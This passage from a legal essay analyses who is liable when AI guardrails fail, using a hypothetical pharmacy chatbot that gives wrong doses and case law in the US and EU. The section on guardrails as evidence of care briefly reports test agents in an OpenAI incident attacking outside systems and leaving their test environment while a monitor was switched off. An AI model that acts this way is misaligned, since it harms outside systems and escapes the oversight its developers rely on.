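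Planning also depends on somebody foreseeing the harm. The chain's responsibility table had no row for the quality of patient records until the records of two men named Jan Kowalski were merged. An organisation can make one person responsible for whatever the table leaves out, with the power to stop the system while others work out what is happening. That person wouldn't be to blame for every unforeseen harm, but would have to answer for how long the organisation took to react.

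Even when somebody accepts the blame, an explanation may still be missing. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) includes among its gaps the case where nobody can explain what a system did and why. A director of the pharmacy chain could apologise to the father, pay him and resign without being able to tell him why the model called three tablets safe. Assigning roles can't guarantee that explanation, because even the developer may not have it. The chain can still explain why it let the model answer the question without a pharmacist when it couldn't inspect the model's reasoning.

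Johnson's argument is convincing for most guardrail failures, because guardrails exist so that people don't have to predict everything a model will do. It is less convincing where the people who have a duty lack the power to fulfil it, or where no single organisation can assign duties to all the others.

### When a guardrail is evidence of care

Companies tend to point to their safeguards after an accident. OpenAI's technical report argues that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. In early experiments, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Auto-Review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

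If those results hold up, they are good news for customers, but they also make it harder to defend OpenAI's decision to leave Auto-Review off in July, because the tool suited the problem. The company can say that it learned this only afterwards, and that full commercial safeguards would have distorted a test of hacking ability. That is a reasonable defence of leaving off the classifiers that block hacking, but a weak one for running the test without any monitoring for agents leaving the test environment.

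The pharmacy chain might tell the father that it had bought a respected filter, but nobody had checked whether the filter covered questions about doses, so the purchase shows only that the chain was worried about some other risk. It would have been evidence of care if someone had tested the filter on questions about doses, found that it caught 90% of the dangerous replies and arranged for pharmacists to read the alerts. The reply in his daughter's case might then have been one of the 10% that got through. The chain would still owe him an explanation, but it could show that it had taken the danger seriously.

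Relying on the filter may stop being a good defence once the chain learns of a weakness. Suppose that in March a pharmacist reports that the filter misses most of the dangerous messages written in Polish. If the chain sends Polish messages to a person while the supplier works on a repair, that response is evidence that it was careful. If the chain does nothing and a Polish customer comes to harm in May, it can no longer defend itself by saying that it trusted the filter, because it had known about the problem since March.

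A company with good records may look worse than one with none. If a second pharmacy chain had no filter and kept no logs, no one would find an ignored alert after an accident there, whereas the first chain's log might show exactly when a pharmacist failed to open one. An investigator should compare both chains with what a careful pharmacy would have done, and the second chain's lack of records would then count against it.

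Warnings to users need the same scrutiny. The chain could add "This assistant can make mistakes, so check with a pharmacist" to every reply. That might prevent some harm at two in the afternoon, when a pharmacist is one tap away, but at midnight it mostly shifts the blame to a daughter who turned to the assistant because the branch was closed and nobody answered the phone.

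## Deciding who is legally liable

What the father must prove about the guardrail to win compensation depends on which legal claim he brings. A warning that the assistant can make mistakes may help the chain if he claims that the chain was careless, but it helps much less if he claims that the assistant was a defective product.

### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the injured man must show that the pharmacy chain owed him a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable pharmacy would have been, and so caused his injury. He can't prove carelessness just by showing that the filter missed something, because a careful company's filter also misses things. He needs to identify a careless decision by the chain, such as letting the assistant discuss doses without checking what the filter covered.

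American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the chance of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose the chain raises a filter's threshold from 0.40 to 0.50. As in the earlier example, the filter then flags 396 fewer harmless messages a week but misses six more harmful ones. If each false alarm costs $10 in staff and customer time, the change saves $3,960 a week. If one in 50 missed messages leads to an injury with $200,000 in damages, the six extra misses cost an average of 6 × 0.02 × $200,000, or $24,000 a week. On those figures, the change was careless. Juries rarely do this calculation, and the 1 in 50 is a guess, but a written estimate from before the change would be useful evidence for one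 side or the other.

The father must also show that the careless decision let the message through. The old setting missed four in every 100 harmful messages and the new one misses ten, so the old setting would have caught six of those ten. That gives a 60% chance that it would have caught any particular miss, which is enough where the court's test is whether something is more likely than not. If the old setting had missed six in 100, the chance would be 40% and the claim could fail. Courts are often wary of relying on statistics alone, but a log of the message's score removes the need for them. A score of 0.46, for example, would show that the message got through because the threshold was changed.

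Courts consider common practice when judging whether a company was careful, but it doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap precaution. A chain could therefore lose even if its competitors also lack dose filters. Published guidance from bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can help either side, depending on whether the chain followed it.

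### Contract and misrepresentation

The father has no contract with any of the companies. His daughter may have one with the chain, but she wasn't injured. Contract claims matter more between the businesses. If the filter supplier promised to catch 95% of dangerous replies on an agreed test, the chain can run the test and sue over any shortfall. If the supplier promised only "industry-leading protection", the chain would struggle to show a breach.

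Someone who sues a company for negligent misrepresentation must show that the company carelessly made a false statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. They don't have to explain how the software works.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt won a claim against the airline over incorrect information from its chatbot. After his grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. It linked to a page on the airline's website that said he couldn't. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

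The reasoning would help the father, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind courts. The case was also about lost money, not an injury. Air Canada offered no evidence about how it had built or checked the chatbot, so the tribunal never had to decide how much checking would have been enough.

### Breach of a statute

In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence, or as evidence of it, if lawmakers meant the law to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm the claimant suffered. California's SB 53 wouldn't help the father, because lawmakers aimed it at catastrophes.

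Illinois' SB 315 concerns audits, and a law like it would affect an injured patient's claim mainly through evidence. If an auditor had reported that a model gave wrong doses, the developer could hardly say it didn't know. A clean report would help the developer only if the auditor had looked at medical advice, and an auditor concerned with weapons or cyberattacks might not have. SB 315 is a statute, so it isn't a precedent on who must compensate a patient. Before relying on a missed audit, the patient would have to check who may enforce the law and whether the audit was meant to prevent injuries like his.

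### When a poor safeguard is a design defect

Under American product law, a claimant usually challenges the product's design rather than anyone's conduct. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably unsafe. California is easier on claimants because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury.

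A missing safeguard is the simplest case, if the claimant can describe one that would have worked. The father could propose the list of pharmacist-approved replies, and the chain would object that it covers too few questions. Test results would help settle this, especially if the chain had tested the list and rejected it because of the cost.

If the safeguard was merely weak, the claimant needs to point to a better one. In Young's tests, Qwen3Guard caught far more harmful prompts than Llama Guard but also blocked about three times as many harmless ones. A court would have to compare the two on the pharmacy's traffic and count the harm from wrongly blocked questions as well.

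When somebody has disabled a safeguard, liability depends partly on who did it and whether the manufacturer made it easy. New York's courts have decided several cases about machine guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in a moulding machine's safety gate, and the court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a worker's crushed hand. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a forklift's overhead guard was designed to be removable, and the court let the claim against the manufacturer continue. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the court held that a manufacturer may have to warn users against removing a guard even when it isn't liable for the design.

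A filter with an adjustable threshold resembles the forklift more than the moulding machine, because the supplier built the adjustment in and expects customers to use it. The supplier could reduce its risk by setting a minimum level of protection, or by showing how many dangerous replies each setting is likely to miss. No court appears to have applied these cases to an AI filter.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

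American product liability law traditionally covers physical things, not ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a defective product after readers relied on it and were poisoned. An AI company can argue that a chatbot's answer is more like the guide than like a machine.

Megan Garcia's case tested that argument. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages and a lack of tools for excluding indecent content. The judge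 also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, and let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component.

The distinction between the app and its ideas helps the father if he complains that the chain released software without a check on doses, because that complaint is about design. If he complains only about the sentence that called three tablets safe, the chain can compare it to the mushroom guide. The distinction won't always hold, since a filter for wrong doses has to judge the content of each answer.

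The ruling is a weak precedent. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so nobody proved that the app was defective or had caused the death. A decision by one trial judge also doesn't bind other judges. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so there will be no verdict or appeal. The Raine family's claims against OpenAI rest partly on a similar theory and may lead to a fuller ruling.

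### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company might otherwise use that argument to deny that its own conduct led to the harm.

The law bars the companies from arguing that the model acted by itself, but it creates no new duty. The father must still prove carelessness or a defect. The companies may still argue that the answer didn't cause his injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. These arguments can look much like the banned one. For example, a company may argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would say, but not that the model decided to say it by itself. Courts will have to separate these arguments, and no appellate court appears to have done so yet.

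### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will give claimants a clearer route to compensation. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Individuals, but not companies, can claim for death, physical or psychological injury, damaged property and lost personal data.

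The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly makes software a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs printed with the law, this includes AI systems and software used through the cloud. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts their own name on it. If the pharmacy chain puts its own brand on the assistant, it is therefore probably a manufacturer, even though it didn't train the model.

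The maker of a component can also be liable if the chain built the component into the assistant and it made the assistant defective. The rented model and the bought-in filter are both likely to count as components. The chain is liable for defects in these components as well as for defects it introduced itself.

The recitals exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book. Under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021) that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The chain could argue that a wrong dose is the same kind of mistake. The father could reply that the assistant's software produced the advice as it ran, and that he is complaining about the missing check. His argument seems stronger, because otherwise the new rules would do little for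 people injured by chatbots, but no court has decided the point.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. The court must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, the product's ability to keep learning and the effect of other products connected to it. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a filter sold to catch wrong doses fits the description well. Missing one wrong dose wouldn't automatically make the filter defective, because the court weighs that failure along with the other circumstances.

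A company can't make a defective product acceptable merely by adding warnings, so a line telling customers to check with a pharmacist won't protect the chain if the assistant is otherwise unsafe. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself show that the old one was defective, so the chain can improve its filter after an accident without conceding the case.

#### Updates and control

Manufacturers used to be able to avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after they had released the product. The European Union has removed this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates itself or through others. The chain can change the assistant's prompt and thresholds every day, so it remains responsible for the assistant's current condition.

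An update can also bring an older product under the new rules. Under the Directive, unless product safety rules set another standard, this happens only if the update changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Letting an assistant that only reported opening hours start recommending doses would probably qualify, but fixing a typing error in the system prompt wouldn't. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes the test more broadly, warning that any substantial modification or update might bring an older product under the rules.

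#### Evidence and presumptions

The father has to prove the defect, his injury and the connection between them. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order the company he is suing to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, test results and records of threshold changes. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

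A court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. According to the recitals, a product without the logging that the law requires does not meet such a requirement. If the father proves a defect and his injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

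If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning, and under them he needn't explain how the AI system works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what its own staff knew. Since researchers have long known that language models make factual mistakes, this defence looks weak in cases involving wrong doses.

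#### Several companies, one injury

If several companies are liable for the same injury, the father can claim the whole amount from any of them without first working out each one's share of the responsibility. The companies can then dispute their shares among themselves under national law. They can't use a contract to limit what they owe him. The amount can be reduced if his own carelessness contributed to the injury, but not because someone outside the group also contributed, for instance by exploiting a security flaw.

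A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to recover its losses from that firm. The injured person can still sue the small firm directly.

An injured person has three years to start a case from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and whom to sue. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

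### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written in the summer, reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. Germany published its Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished in early November, but Lithuania and Germany had also finished by then.

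Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Ireland had not published a draft, although Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the responsible department expected to be on time.

The delay matters because a directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until a country has adopted it, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Faccini Dori* (1994). National judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and someone harmed by the delay may be able to sue the government. But a patient injured in a country that hasn't adopted the Directive could still have a weaker claim against the same chain than a patient in a country that has.

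National laws also differ on some points. Finland doesn't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden propose to ease the burden of proof for claimants whose difficulties are less than "excessive", but Reed Smith questions whether the Directive permits this. German courts can also order disclosure from companies that aren't being sued, such as a software supplier. But the presumption of a defect applies only when a defendant withholds evidence, as A&O Shearman explains, so a German claimant has a reason to sue the filter supplier along with the chain.

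The Directive leaves ordinary negligence claims to each country. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes lawmakers as split over reviving the proposal. Italy has acted alone, and since 30 September people harmed by an AI system there can seek disclosure, benefit from a rebuttable presumption of causation and claim directly from a liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

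In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed treating software and AI as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the Commission's final report. Existing law applies until then, except in Northern Ireland, which must follow the EU rules.

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The EU AI Act divides safety duties between a system's provider, which offers it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, but it doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, control the quality of data, prepare technical documents, build in logging and human oversight, and check that the system meets the rules. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor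 it. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider.

A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its name on it, substantially modifying it, or giving an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If regulators treat dose advice as a medical purpose, the chain might become a provider by turning a general chatbot into a dosing assistant. It would then have duties that require information it doesn't have.

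The Act addresses that problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component, tool or service for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. The rule exempts most free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. The chain could use the agreement to demand notice of model changes and test results for the filter.

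These duties, like incident reporting for high-risk systems, have been postponed to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, Mondaq reports. Once they apply, a breach could help a patient's claim, because a court can presume a defect when a mandatory safety rule has been broken. Until then, a claimant can't rely on such a breach, although a court may still find the assistant unsafe.

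### One injury and three mistakes

Suppose the chain launches a new version of its assistant in January 2027, under its own brand and with a dose filter. The supplier had advertised that the filter catches 99% of dangerous dosage advice but had never tested that claim. In March the chain raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 to cut false alarms. In April the developer replaces the model without telling the chain. A week later, the assistant tells a patient, Mrs Nowak, that she may take twice the maximum dose of a painkiller. The filter scores the reply 0.46 and lets it through, and Mrs Nowak suffers liver damage.

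The table assumes an EU country that has adopted the Directive and an American state with ordinary negligence and product law.

| Party | Likely exposure in the EU | Likely exposure in the US | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | High, as manufacturer of the whole assistant | High in negligence, uncertain in product law | The change of threshold was a reasonable trade-off |
| Developer | Moderate, as maker of a component | Moderate in negligence, uncertain in product law | The chain chose to use a general model for doses |
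| Filter supplier | Moderate to high, as maker of a safety component | Substantial for the false figure, uncertain in product law | The chain's setting, not the filter, let the reply through |

Mrs Nowak's strongest claim is against the chain. In the EU, she can argue that the public doesn't expect a pharmacy's assistant to recommend a double dose, and the chain can't avoid liability by blaming a component. In the US, she can use the log to show that the old threshold would have caught the reply. The chain could answer that its pharmacists were overlooking real alarms among the false ones, so a higher threshold made patients safer overall. That defence would be credible if the chain had measured the problem and written down its reasons in March.

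American product law is less predictable for the chain. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb* (1985), California's Supreme Court held that a pharmacy dispensing a prescription drug provides a service, so it isn't liable without fault for defects in the drug. The chain would argue that its assistant is part of the same service. Mrs Nowak would reply that an app used by thousands of customers is very different from a pharmacist serving one person. No court has settled the question.

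The developer's failure to give notice isn't a product defect in itself. Mrs Nowak has to show that the new model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and she could start by comparing it with the old one. If her question produces a dangerous answer 20 times in 1,000 attempts with the new model and twice with the old one, the change accounts for about 18 of the 20, or 90%. She would need the old version to run this test, and if only the developer has it, she would need a disclosure order.

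The lack of notice matters more in negligence. If the developer had warned the chain, the chain could have rerun its tests before patients used the new model. The developer would question whether the chain would have done so and whether its tests included this painkiller. In America, terms of use forbidding medical advice without a pharmacist's review would help the developer. In the EU, the maker of a component isn't liable if the defect results from the design of the finished product. The developer could therefore argue that the chain should never have let a general model answer dosage questions alone. A court would probably have to decide how far a developer may rely on that argument when it knows that pharmacies are among its customers.

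The supplier has a similar argument about the threshold. But it offered the setting, and its advertisement may have made the change look safe. A company that believes its filter catches 99% of dangerous replies has less reason to worry about a higher threshold. Mrs Nowak never saw the advertisement, but that may not defeat her claim in the US. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable to a third person whom it foreseeably endangers, if the recipient acted on it and that action caused physical harm. She would need evidence that the chain relied on the 99% figure when it raised the threshold, such as an email quoting it.

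American regulators could also pursue the supplier. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Tests had put its accuracy on general text at 53%. Workado agreed to stop making claims without good evidence. The settlement indicates what evidence a seller needs before it publishes an accuracy figure, though it isn't a court ruling and wouldn't pay Mrs Nowak anything.

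The cloud host has the lowest legal exposure if it only ran the servers. Its exposure would be greater if it had chosen the new model version or promised to give notice.

### Who recovers from whom

Suppose a court values Mrs Nowak's medical costs and lost earnings at 200,000 and her pain at 100,000. It then assigns 50% of the responsibility to the chain, 30% to the supplier and 20% to the developer.

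In the EU, she can collect all 300,000 from the chain if national law compensates pain. If national law divides the loss by responsibility, the chain can then seek 90,000 from the supplier and 60,000 from the developer. A contract can limit these two amounts, but not what she collects. If the supplier's contract caps its payments at 40,000 and the developer pays in full, the chain bears 200,000 instead of 150,000. If the supplier is a small firm and the chain has waived its claim against it, the chain bears 240,000.

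In California, each negligent defendant can be made to pay all of the financial losses, but only its own share of the compensation for pain. Mrs Nowak could collect the 200,000 for financial losses and half of the 100,000 for pain from the chain, and would have to seek the remaining 50,000 from the other two defendants. If the supplier were bankrupt, she would lose its 30,000 share. Under the EU rules, the chain would bear that loss.

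The chain could try to avoid the supplier's liability cap by proving that the supplier deceived it, since courts often refuse to let a company limit its liability for its own fraud. An internal message such as "We never tested this" would be strong evidence, but a careless mistake about the figure probably wouldn't be enough. The chain would also lose any indemnity that requires the filter to stay at an agreed threshold, because it changed the threshold in March.

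The chain could find it hardest to recover damages from the developer. The developer's standard terms, which the chain may have accepted without negotiation, may cap its liability and allow it to change the model at any time. The chain could still rely on an explicit promise of 30 days' notice. Without one, it might have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care outside the contract, and courts are often reluctant to add duties that two businesses left out of their agreement.
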